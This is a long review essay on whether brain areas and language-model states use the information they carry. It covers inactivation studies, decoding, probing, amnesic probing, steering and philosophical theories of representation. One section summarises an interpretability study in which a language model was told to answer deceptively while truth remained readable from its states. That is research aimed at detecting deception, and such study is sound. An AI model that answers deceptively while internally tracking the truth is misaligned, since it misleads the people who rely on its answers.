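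Katz and colleagues argued that the brain had not compensated for the loss of LIP, because the lack of an effect was stable across trials and sessions. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) did report compensation, in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two timescales*. They silenced LIP on one side in four monkeys, which clearly biased the monkeys' decisions. The bias faded within a session while the neurons were still silent, and it shrank from one session to the next. LIP therefore probably contributes to these decisions in an intact brain. The result of Katz and colleagues is better evidence that monkeys can make the decisions without LIP than that they never use it.

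Silencing a brain area can also make it seem necessary for a behavior that the brain can produce without it. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, found that temporarily silencing the motor cortex disrupted a movement sequence that rats had learned, but rats whose motor cortex had been permanently destroyed could still perform it. The sudden silence seems to have disturbed other areas that normally receive input from the motor cortex, and these areas recover with time. A quick intervention leaves the brain less time to compensate but may cause more side effects. The evidence that a brain uses information is therefore strongest when silencing and stimulation agree and stimulation has the specific effect expected from the information's content.

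### The decoder's dictum

Many brain-scanning studies include no intervention. In these studies, when researchers can decode information from patterns of neural activity, they infer that the patterns represent it. In *Decoding the Brain* (2019), the philosophers Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein call the assumption behind this inference the "decoder's dictum". It holds that successful decoding is strong evidence that the patterns represent the decoded information.

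Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein argue that the dictum is false because a decoder may exploit information that the brain can't or doesn't use. The brain may have no process with the decoder's connections or weights. The patterns Williams and colleagues found in early visual areas are an example, since a decoder could read the category from them whether or not the person answered correctly.

Successfully decoding information with a linear decoder doesn't show that the brain uses it, because this tests only whether the format is usable. High accuracy doesn't show use either, because an unused copy of a signal can be decoded as accurately as the original.

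Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein suggest strengthening the inference by connecting the decoder to behaviour. A linear decoder that separates animals from other objects draws a boundary between two sets of activity patterns. If the brain uses a similar boundary, people should be quicker to classify an object whose pattern lies far from the boundary, because the evidence is clearer. Finding this relation is a good reason to prefer one area or decoder to another. But it is still a correlation, and it would also hold in an area that just receives a copy of the signal people use.

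### Intersection information

A neural response can carry information about both the stimulus and the animal's choice even when the two are unrelated. Suppose a stimulus is equally likely to be on the left or right, and a mouse ignores it and guesses. One group of neurons matches the side of the stimulus and another matches the mouse's choice. Together they carry 1 bit about the stimulus and 1 bit about the choice, but the mouse uses none of the information about the stimulus.

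Intersection information measures only the part that the stimulus, the response and the choice have in common. Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant for behavior*, define it as

I_II = min{ SI(s:{r;b}), SI(b:{r;s}) }

where s is the stimulus, r is the neural response and b is the behavioural choice. SI(s:{r;b}) is the information about s that r and b share, meaning the part that someone could get from either one alone. SI(b:{r;s}) is the information about b that r and s share. The result can't exceed the mutual information between any two of the three variables. For the guessing mouse, the stimulus and the choice are independent, so the intersection information is 0.

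Now suppose that r matches the side of the stimulus 80% of the time and the mouse always chooses the side that r indicates. The response and the choice carry the same 0.28 bits about the stimulus, so the intersection information is also 0.28 bits, as it should be for a measure of use.

But if a second area holds a perfect copy of r and sends its output nowhere, its intersection information is also 0.28 bits. Silencing r would reduce the mouse to guessing, while silencing the copy would not affect its behavior. No statistic calculated from s, the response and b can distinguish the two areas, because their responses are identical. Recording both areas doesn't help if the copy is perfect, and if it is imperfect, there may still be a third area that nobody recorded.

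Pohl and colleagues describe removing one common cause by holding the stimulus fixed. In a study by Bradley and colleagues, monkeys watched the flat image of a rotating transparent cylinder. The image is ambiguous, so the cylinder seemed to reverse direction from time to time although the stimulus hadn't changed. Activity in MT predicted which direction the monkeys reported. The stimulus can't explain this relation, but a signal from elsewhere could have affected both MT and the report. Statistical measures are therefore most useful for choosing which neurons to stimulate or silence.

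### Causal mediators

Even when an intervention shows that a state makes a difference, the state may not be a representation. Krakauer and Ramsey object, partly against Pohl and colleagues, that it may be just a link in a causal chain. According to Sprevak and Fallon's summary, Krakauer and Ramsey hold that such a "causal mediator" offers as much explanation and prediction as a representation would.

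In the case of MT, the moving dots make certain neurons fire, the firing affects other neurons, and those neurons move the eyes. An electric current increases the firing, which changes the eye movement. This account predicts the experiment's result without mentioning representation. The objection derives from *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), in which Ramsey requires an explanation of what a state does in a system that makes it function as a representation. He points out that the immune system responds reliably to infections, but we don't say that its job is to represent them.

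One reply is that the prediction depends on content, because an experimenter can't know which way the current will push a monkey's choice without knowing which direction of motion the neurons normally respond to. But the prediction alone doesn't settle the dispute, because Krakauer and Ramsey could accept this and treat it as one more causal fact that neurons excited by upward motion also cause reports of upward motion.

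In *Neural Representations Observed*, Thomson and Piccinini (2018) go further and claim that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations. For a sensory signal to count as a representation, they require that it carry information about something outside the system, that similar signals correspond to similar external states, and that the system use the signals to guide behaviour. MT fits this definition well. But a sceptic can agree that MT meets all three conditions and still reject the definition, so the experiments support the conclusion only for someone who accepts it.

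Mace concedes in a discussion with a reader that the causal organisation provides much of the real explanation, but holds that talk of representation lets researchers connect the causal process to factors outside the system. Heemskerk's *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (2025) defends a stronger role for content in explanation, against Egan's argument that content has no such role.

The case for content seems strongest when one signal can contribute to many different actions. If the same activity in MT can guide an eye movement, a reach or a decision to wait, depending on the task, a list of its causal links has to grow with each new task. Saying that the neurons represent upward motion explains why all those actions are appropriate when something moves upwards. This also meets Krakauer and Ramsey's demand for evidence about how higher-level computations use the state. An experiment in which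 one signal always leads to one response gives much weaker support.

### Commands and triggers

The same difficulty arises for states that direct action. A motor command supposedly has content such as "grasp the cup", but a state that makes a muscle contract may simply cause the contraction without having any content. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, calls such a purely causal state a trigger.

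Ward's test is whether a brain state can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. A state in the premotor cortex might lead a monkey to grasp an object with different fingers, or along a different path if something is in the way. It then makes sense to say that the state represents grasping, because this explains why the monkey succeeds in varied circumstances. A nerve cell that runs from the spinal cord to a muscle has only one way to produce a contraction. Calling its firing a command adds nothing to the causal explanation, just as calling the heartbeat a command to the blood would add nothing to the explanation of how the heart distributes oxygen.

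The state doesn't have to produce different behaviours in practice, as long as it would if circumstances changed. But it does have to make a specific contribution, so that small changes in the state lead to small changes in the outcome. Activity in the cerebellum that maintains balance helps a person throw a ball, but it doesn't represent "throw the ball", because it contributes to many other actions in the same way.

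We can use this to test whether place cells' activity for the reward zone amounts to the command "lick now". An experimenter could change the task so that the mouse has to press a lever to get the sugar water, then activate the same cells. If the mouse licked regardless, the activity would look like a trigger for licking. If it pressed the lever, the activity might be a command to get the reward, or it might equally represent the mouse's position and leave the choice of action to other processes. Ward's criterion, which separates commands from triggers, doesn't decide whether the activity is a command or a description.

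One difficulty is that any behaviour can be divided into finer ones. A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if these count as different behaviours, the heart has several ways of distributing oxygen, so it would qualify as representing its goal. Ward considers two replies. The first is that scientists could count behaviours as different only when the difference matters to their explanation, but then whether a state is a representation depends on what they are trying to explain. The second is that two behaviours could count as different only if the process that takes up the state treats them differently, which Ward admits might be circular.

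Ward accepts that the proposal would disqualify many of the "motor commands" that neuroscientists describe from counting as representations. It also seems to conflict with a common view in signalling theory that a signal is more of an instruction the more rigidly the receiver responds to it. Ward replies that those theorists assume the signal is a representation and ask what kind it is, whereas the test is meant to determine whether it is a representation at all.

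### Unexploited content

Robert Cummins and colleagues argue in *Representation and Unexploited Content* (2006) that a brain can represent something before it learns to use it, so representation does not require actual use. An animal can have an internal state whose structure contains more than the animal can currently exploit, and can later learn to exploit the rest. A rat might use its map of a maze only to follow one familiar route, and later learn to work out a shortcut from the same map. The rat could learn this only because the layout that makes the shortcut possible was already in the map. If representation required actual use, the map would not have represented that layout until the rat learned to use it.

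Law and Gold (2008), in *Neural correlates of perceptual learning in a sensory-motor, but not a sensory, cortical area*, recorded from MT and LIP while they trained two monkeys to judge moving dots. As the monkeys became much better at judging weak motion, the responses of LIP neurons changed, but those of MT neurons did not. Apparently, the information in MT had been good enough from the start, and the monkeys learned to interpret it better.

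A defender of the strict view can say that MT carried information about weak motion before training and came to represent it afterwards. This is consistent, but it makes the neurons' content depend on changes elsewhere in the brain. Such changes could also remove content. Chowdhury and DeAngelis (2008), in *Fine discrimination training alters the causal contribution of macaque area MT to depth perception*, found that silencing MT severely impaired monkeys' ability to tell near from far. After the monkeys learned to judge much finer differences in depth, silencing MT no longer impaired the original task, although the MT neurons' depth preferences had not changed. On the strict view, those neurons had stopped representing near and far for this task.

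We could avoid this result by requiring only that the animal be able to learn to use the information. That requirement needs a limit, because with enough training and rewiring a brain might learn to use almost anything a decoder can find. Experiments could set that limit. The monkeys that Sadtler and colleagues trained readily learned new uses for familiar patterns of activity, but mostly failed to produce unfamiliar ones within a session. Similar experiments could measure how much training an animal needs before it can act on information it has so far ignored. In the mice with very precise visual signals, they could measure how far practice narrows the gap between 0.35 degrees and what the mice can report.

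## Testing whether an artificial network uses the information it carries

Experiments on brains leave gaps because nobody can record every neuron or change one signal without disturbing others. With an artificial network, a researcher can record every internal state, set any part to an exact value, and run the network again on the same input. The connections stay the same unless someone trains the network further, so it can't recover from damage over days as a monkey can. If one signal is a perfect copy of another, the researcher can't tell them apart statistically, but can alter each one separately and see whether the output changes.

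Most of these experiments use language models, and researchers usually treat the vector for a word at one layer as the internal state.

### Probing

Probing tests whether a state carries information about a property in a form that a chosen kind of decoder can read. A researcher who wants to know whether a model's states carry information about parts of speech would take these steps:

1. Run the model on sentences in which people have already labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on.
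2. Record the state for each word at one layer, leaving the model itself unchanged.
3. Train a probe to predict the label from the state.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on new sentences, and compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

A score well above that baseline shows that the states carry information about parts of speech, or about something correlated with them, such as the identity of the word. A flexible probe could recognise the word "table" from its state and memorise that "table" is usually a noun.

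In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels and kept that label the same in every sentence, so "table" might always have label 12. The labels are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering its label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. The results below are for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model.

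| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units memorises so well that we can learn little about grammar from its score. Comparing selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer looks better. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may arise because words are easier to identify from it.

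*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks for not resembling language. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but always has the same label in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reached 74% on random labels. That result would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. Researchers still use control tasks, for instance in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

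Selectivity is best understood as a check on claims about format. A probe that succeeds on new sentences by recognising words has still found information about parts of speech, because knowing the word helps predict its part of speech. But its success doesn't show that the model has sorted words into nouns and verbs. Neither a high score nor high selectivity shows that the model uses the information the probe reads.

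### Information that the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether networks hold information that doesn't help with the task they learned. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard collection of sentence pairs, the researchers selected 69,652 training pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense. Tense never varied in these pairs, so a network couldn't use it to solve the task. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs.

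They then probed both sets of networks for tense, using sentences in the past and the present. Guessing would be right half the time. In one design, the probe was right 82.8% of the time for the network that had seen only the past tense and 82.9% for the other. They also probed for whether the subject was singular or plural (78.8% and 79.5%) and whether the object was singular or plural (75.5% and 76.1%).

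Most of this information came from the word embeddings the networks started with, which had been trained earlier on other text and already reflected tense. When networks of this design started with random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to just over 60%. It was still about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

In an artificial version of the task, the "sentences" were strings of the letters a and b, and the network had to determine whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a c at random into half the strings. A probe could detect the c well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. The probe did worse when the network had fewer units. A large network apparently has room for information the task doesn't require, and training may do nothing to remove it.

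These results show that a probe can score highly on a property the task doesn't need. The researchers did not alter the states of the network trained on ordinary sentences, so the results don't establish whether that network uses tense.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did alter them. They worked with BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. To remove a property, they trained a linear probe for it and then deleted the part of the state that the probe relied on. For a probe that reads a single direction w, with length 1, the new state is

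r′ = r − (w·r)w

A new probe may find the property along another direction, so they repeated the process until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction before | Word prediction after | After removing random directions |
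|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation to another word | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A linear probe could tell fairly well where phrases began and ended, but removing this information did not hurt the network's performance. Removing part-of-speech information hurt it a great deal, and removing random directions hurt it far less. The last row is much weaker evidence, because removing 738 directions destroys nearly everything in the state, whichever directions they are. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, a probe's accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage from removal.

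The finding about phrases is limited because BERT could see the words it was predicting, which made the task unusually easy. When the researchers hid each word, removing the start of phrases lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and removing the end lowered it to 56.2%, slightly more than random removal did. These tests also changed only the final layer. Removing the same information from some middle layers had a larger effect, so BERT may use phrase boundaries earlier and then leave them in the state.

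The method also removes only what a linear probe can read. When Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one of the early layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers came within about 6 to 13 percentage points of their usual accuracy. Later layers can evidently reconstruct the property from what remains. If removing a property at an early layer does not affect the output, the network may still use that property, because later layers may have reconstructed it.

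### Reading and steering

Researchers can also add a direction to a state, which they call steering. If adding a "truth" direction makes a model give more true answers, that direction has a causal effect. The new state is

r′ = r + a·w

where a is the strength of the push. Researchers often take w from a probe, on the assumption that the best direction for reading a property is also the best for changing it.

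The direction that best decodes a feature may not be the best direction for imitating a change in it. Suppose one unit holds a feature plus noise, r1 = s + n, and another holds only the same noise, r2 = n. The best probe subtracts r2 from r1, which cancels the noise and leaves exactly s. Steering along the probe's direction would raise r1 and lower r2, even though s affects only r1. The difference between the average state when s is high and when it is low points along r1 alone. This direction is a worse probe because it includes the noise, but it is better for imitating a change in s.

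Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the average states with and without the property, Σ describes how states vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula corrects strongly for variation within the groups. When λ is very large, w becomes the plain difference between the averages. To compare the directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker measured each one's effect at a strength chosen so that all of them changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

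The experiments covered truthfulness and positive sentiment in three language models from different developers, with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The best probes ranked a random example with the property above one without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference between the average representations of examples with and without the property. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had only 21–64% of the effect of steering with that difference. The best steering direction was closer than the best probe to the difference between averages in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property.

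The gap was much smaller for sentiment, where the best probe steered about as well as the difference between averages. A direction between these two steered 27–56% better than the difference between averages, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering.

The models may still use the information. In the example with two units, a network could depend entirely on s yet respond weakly to a push along the best probe's direction. A weak effect from steering with a probe is therefore poor evidence that a network doesn't use the information.

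In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model, to answer deceptively when judging whether factual statements were true. A probe could read whether a statement was true from the model's internal states. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a state as a sum of features from a fixed list, in this case 16,384 of them, with only a few active at once. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to small changes in them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

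Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features had a much larger effect on the probe's output. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips were not a sign that it had stopped doing the task.

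Features on both lists were bound to do well to some extent, because one list ranks features by their influence on the answer. The small effect of the other features is more informative, but it depends on the method. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked features on half the statements and tested them on the rest, the gap narrowed to 12% versus 8.5%. Their ranking by alignment also ignored how active each feature was, and removing an inactive feature has no effect. A selection that accounted for activity flipped 17.6% of answers. So the experiment is good evidence against judging a feature's importance by the probe's weights, but weaker evidence that the network doesn't use most of what the probe detects.

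In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between a probe's detection of medical hazards and a model's answers. They gave 400 patient cases to the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 7B. Doctors had judged 144 of the cases hazardous, and the model's answers identified 65 of these (45%). A linear probe on the model's states ranked a random hazardous case above a random harmless one 98.2% of the time. The researchers then steered the model along the difference between its average state for hazards it had caught and its average state for those it had missed. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 misses but made the model miss 4 of the 65 hazards it had caught.

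The gap is probably smaller than the difference between these two percentages. One measures how well the probe ranks cases, while the other measures the share of hazards caught at a particular threshold. Also, doctors wrote 200 of the cases, including 132 of the hazards, while the other 200 were real messages with only 12 hazards. A probe that recognised only the source of each case would score about 83% on the ranking measure, so some of the actual probe's success may reflect the style of the writing rather than the danger to the patient.

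### Harding's criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, combines probing and intervention into a test of whether a model's states represent a property. There are three criteria:

- Information: the states carry information about the property. A probe that succeeds on new data is enough to show this.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task. To test this, a researcher makes the state less informative about the property, according to every probe that plausibly reads it as the later layers do, without affecting probes for other properties. The output should then get worse in the expected way.
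- Misrepresentation: a state can get the property wrong. A particular state does so if moving it towards the correct value, again without affecting other properties, improves the output in the expected way.

The condition "in the expected way" rules out general damage to the model. Suppose a model has to continue "The man with the children". If an intervention removes the information about whether the subject is singular, "is" and "are" should become about equally likely. If the model switches from "is" to "was" instead, the intervention has probably changed something else.

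In the experiment by Elazar and colleagues, a probe identified part of speech from BERT's states 92% of the time, while always guessing the most common label would score 32%, so the states meet the information criterion. There is also good evidence that BERT uses this information. Removing it did much more damage than the random control. Where BERT had predicted "and", "of" and "a", it now predicted words like "rotate", "say" and "final", as we would expect if it no longer had information about which type of word belonged there.

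The experiment is less convincing as evidence that other properties stayed the same, because removing 264 directions is a large change. Elazar and colleagues checked this by giving BERT a separate code for each word's part of speech and retraining the output stage. Accuracy recovered to 97.3%, so the removal seems to have destroyed little else of importance, although the retraining itself may have raised accuracy. They did not test misrepresentation. We could test it by finding a gap where BERT wrongly predicts a verb, moving its state towards "noun", and checking whether the correct word becomes more likely. When the words are visible, phrase boundaries in the final layer meet only the information criterion.

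In a sample of 800 statements, Tiwari and colleagues found that removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. They reasonably take the consistent direction as a sign of causal control. But losing information about truth should leave a model uncertain, and this intervention mostly pushed it towards one answer. By Harding's requirement about expected effects, the intervention looks more like setting the property to a new value than erasing it.

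*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria depend on the task. The same states could represent part of speech when BERT predicts words but not when it judges whether a review is positive, which makes claims about representation less general. This is a real drawback, but any claim of use has to specify a task. The paper also argues that misrepresentation needn't be a criterion, because it doesn't explain anything by itself. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) finds the criterion natural in a small network that compares its inputs. Part of the network may treat two different inputs as the same, which may help explain why the network gives the wrong answer.

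### Interventions that mislead

An intervention can put a network into a state that no ordinary input would produce. The output may then change because the later layers receive something unfamiliar, even if they never use the property. Basu and colleagues found an example in a second model, Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through thousands of named medical concepts. Suppressing concepts related to the hazard corrected 17 of 85 missed hazards but spoiled 25 of 47 correct detections. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 and spoiled 29. Without the random control, the 17 corrections might have looked like evidence that the chosen concepts mattered.

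An intervention can also switch on a pathway the network doesn't normally use, which is a more deceptive problem. Suppose a network judges whether sentences are true, and it reaches its answers without using two of its units. The first is 1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, but no later layer takes input from it. The second is always 0, but if it rose to 1, a later layer would output "true".

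A probe can read truth along the direction that gives both units equal weight, because of the first unit. If a researcher takes a false sentence and replaces its position along this direction with that of a true sentence, both units increase by 1, from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This activates the second unit, and the network answers "true". The change has exactly the predicted effect, even though neither unit plays any part in the network's normal judgements. Removing the direction would also mislead, because it would change the original values to (−0.5, 0.5) and partly activate the second unit.

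Makelov and colleagues called this kind of result an interpretability illusion in 2023. A published reply argued that their definition would also reject intuitively good explanations, and that the illusions in their experiments resulted from how they trained and evaluated the interventions. The two sides disagree about how to define and detect these illusions, but the two-unit example shows that they can occur.

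One check is to change the first unit alone. In the example, this has no effect, which shows that the readable part of the direction is not the part that affects the output. Another is to record the second unit on many ordinary inputs, which would show that it never reaches 1. In a real network with thousands of units, the unused pathway is harder to find because it may be a direction across many of them. Sensible output also doesn't prove that the altered state was normal. Tiwari and colleagues report that removing the shared features took away only 5.7% of the state's length on average, which makes severe damage less likely but can't rule out a small change in an unusual direction.

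### What remains hard despite full access

A researcher who knows every number in a network can calculate exactly how a state affects the next layer. But the calculation describes thousands of numbers and doesn't show which properties to look for, such as being a noun or being true. This also makes Harding's test for use demanding, because the test refers to every plausible probe and every other property, and nobody can list them all. Harding suggests training several probes, controlling for the properties that feature in plausible explanations, and making the smallest change that works. The evidence for use is then a matter of degree.

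A property can also be important yet explain little of the variation in a network's states. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes networks that learned two classifications at once from 32 binary inputs. The easy one was the value of a single input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and both were linearly readable from the last layer before the output. But the easy property explained over 50% of the variation in that layer, and the hard one only about 5%.

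Someone who looked for the strongest patterns would find the easy property and could miss the hard one. The easy property's patterns are stronger partly because networks tend to learn simple properties first. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained a network on the hard classification first. A network can also compute the hard property in several ways, each producing a different pattern, which can spread the property's effects over more directions. An experimenter who already suspects that the network computes whether the sum is odd can train a probe for it and intervene, but little in the data would prompt that suspicion.

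Lampinen and colleagues use the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. An observer could record every step of the calculation and find no readable trace of the quantities involved, although each step depends on them. Ordinary networks have no obvious reason to work like this, but the case shows that full access to a system's states does not guarantee that anyone can work out what it is computing.

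## Error and what a state is about

Researchers often explain a mistake by saying that an internal state misrepresented the world. For example, people sometimes see a face in the front of an electrical socket. Brain scans show some difference between the fusiform face area's response to such a socket and its response to a face, but suppose the two responses were identical. Saying that the area represented a face where there was none assumes that its activity is about faces, rather than some wider category that includes the socket. The information in the activity doesn't justify that assumption.

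### The disjunction problem

Suppose that out of every 100 things a person looks at, 10 are faces, 5 are face-like sockets and 85 are neither, and that the area is active only for the faces and sockets. Its activity carries 0.33 bits about whether the thing is a face, but 0.61 bits about whether it is a face or a socket. If a state's content were whatever the state carries most information about, the content here would be "face or socket" rather than "face". The state would then never be wrong, because it is active only when there is a face or a socket.

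Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, after the logical term for a claim of the form "A or B". It arises whatever the probabilities are. Robins and De Brigard (2024), in *Introduction to the topical collection 'locating representations in the brain'*, give the example of a frog with a dark spot in its visual field. The spot makes it likely that a fly is nearby, but "a fly or an eagle" is always at least as likely as "a fly". Jacob notes in *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* that Dretske's earlier account of information leaves no room for error, because it requires certainty.

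A state's causes don't settle what it is about either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. If a state represented whatever causes it, the "cat" state would represent the paper too, and seeing the paper as a cat would not be a mistake. The problem can also arise without any error. If a friend's talk about a childhood dog reminds someone of a childhood cat, the talk causes a thought about a cat, but the thought isn't about "cats or talk of dogs".

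Jerry Fodor proposed a solution called asymmetric dependence. Suppose a hiker who has learned to recognise copperheads mistakes a water snake for one. The water snake triggers the thought "copperhead" only because copperheads do. If copperheads stopped triggering the thought, water snakes would stop too, but the reverse isn't true, since the hiker could learn to tell the two apart. For Fodor, the thought is about the cause on which its other causes depend. Likewise, sockets would trigger a face-detecting state only because faces do.

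Robins and De Brigard review several objections. The theory can't separate two properties that necessarily occur together, and it struggles with thoughts about unicorns, which have never caused anything. It is also hard to say what makes one causal link more basic than another without assuming that some uses of the thought are correct, which is what the theory is meant to explain.

### Errors of goal, format and use

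Baker and colleagues point out that error becomes possible once we consider more than information. If the face area's task is to help find other people, it fails at that task when it responds to a socket, and "face" describes its content better than "face or socket". But for someone collecting photographs of objects that look like faces, the same response would be a success.

The format of a state can lead to errors even when the state distinguishes the two cases. Suppose faces and sockets produce different patterns of activity, but no weighted sum separates all the faces from all the sockets. The best linear reader will mistake some sockets for faces, while a more powerful reader could avoid all these errors. The linear rule in the earlier two-unit example made this kind of error.

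It would be odd to blame a state for a mistake when the state contains the right answer. The error depends on both the state and its reader, so a researcher who tests the state with too weak a decoder may attribute to an animal errors that it never makes.

A system can also use information wrongly, as Baker and colleagues illustrate with prism glasses. Suppose the glasses swap left and right in the image, and an object is equally likely to be on either side. The wearer's visual state carries 1 bit about the object's side with or without the glasses, because swapping the sides loses no information. But at first the wearer reaches the wrong way every time. The information is present, relevant and in a usable format, but the wearer's brain applies it wrongly.

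Baker and colleagues call this "misuse", although they also find it intuitive to say that the visual system misrepresents where things are. The two descriptions have different consequences if the wearer learns to reach correctly and practice changes only the connection between the visual activity and the arm. If the visual state misrepresented where things were, either it still does, although it now guides the hand to the object, or its content has changed while the activity stayed the same. If the wearer was misusing the state, they have learned to use the same state properly.

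A new use isn't always an error. The visual word form area, a brain region that responds to written words, may have evolved to represent faces and objects. When it responds to a word, the reader isn't mistaking the word for a face. To tell a new use from an error, we need some account of what a state is for.

### Content from function

Teleosemantic theories base content on biological function, and most define a function by its history. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals survive, so pumping is the function. A damaged heart still has that function even if it can't pump. Similarly, a state can have the function of corresponding to a face and fail to do so, which makes error possible. Many of these theories also count learning as a kind of selection, since it preserves the responses that work.

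Dretske's later theory is that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Dretske applied the idea to ocean bacteria that can't tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and so direct them down to sediment with little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their death. If the magnets inside the bacteria have the function of indicating where there is little oxygen, they misrepresent its direction in this case. If their function is to indicate the local magnetic field, they represent it correctly. The bacteria's history is consistent with either function, because they found the sediment by following the field.

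Dretske suggested that a state has definite content only if the creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing. No fixed list of cues could then be the content, because the list could always grow. Barry Loewer objected that a creature's learning stops at death, so the list is eventually complete. The requirement also seems to deny content to senses that work without learning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske later dropped the requirement for content in general but kept it for content that explains behaviour.

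Karen Neander also starts from what causes a state. As Collier explains in *Seeing Past Causes*, Neander's theory is that a simple perceptual state has the content F if and only if it has the function of being caused by F. But an object affects the visual system only through light and the retina, so Neander has to say which of these causes the state is about. She answers that the state is about the object, because the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round.

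Ruth Millikan looks instead at the state's user, or "consumer", and asks what had to be true for the user's past actions to succeed. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau illustrates this approach with monkeys that run into trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. Each response is appropriate only when the corresponding predator is around, so the call means that this predator is around.

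On Millikan's theory, a state can have content without being reliable. The cautious predator alarm in the earlier example could mean "a predator is nearby" even though it was usually false, because running away helped only when there was a predator. The animal's behaviour fitted "there is a serious chance of a predator" equally well, so the theory settles a question that the behaviour left open.

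Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* combines elements of these approaches. A system's tasks are outcomes that it achieves robustly and that have been stabilised by processes such as natural selection, learning from feedback or the organism's own survival. To perform these tasks, the system exploits relations between its states and the world. The relation may be a correlation or a correspondence in structure, like the one between a rat's map and a maze. A state's content depends on the relation that most directly explains how the system performs the task.

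### The frog's prey

Philosophers have tested these theories on the frog, which snaps at small dark things that move. Andrew Richmond's *What really lives in the swamp?* describes the classic experiments, which Jerome Lettvin and colleagues published in 1959. A frog surrounded by motionless food will starve, but it will leap at any object the size of an insect or worm that moves like one. Lettvin and colleagues also recorded from nerve fibres that they assumed drive the capture of prey. The fibres responded to a stimulus that shared only a fly's rough size, shape and movement, but stopped responding when the stimulus no longer moved against the background.

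Later researchers showed toads cardboard cut-outs of worms and flies. The features missing from the cut-outs made little difference to how untrained toads distinguished prey from other things. Collier discusses cells in the toad's brain that respond to worm-like shapes whether or not the shapes are prey.

The frog's visual system responds to how a thing looks and moves, and cannot detect whether it is nutritious. The theories differ on what this means for the content of the state that triggers the snap. The table shows what three of them imply about a healthy frog that snaps at a lead pellet and a frog with brain damage that tries to catch an experimenter's hand. The third theory, Agar's, includes in the content every property that contributed to the success of the snap.

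| Theory | Content of the frog's state | Healthy frog, pellet | Damaged frog, hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | frog food | error | error |
| Neander | something small, dark and moving | no error | error |
| Agar | small, dark, moving food | error | error |

Shea's approach seems to favour the view that the frog's state is about food. The state's correlation with food directly explains how snapping feeds the frog, whereas its correlation with small dark moving things explains this only because those things are often food.

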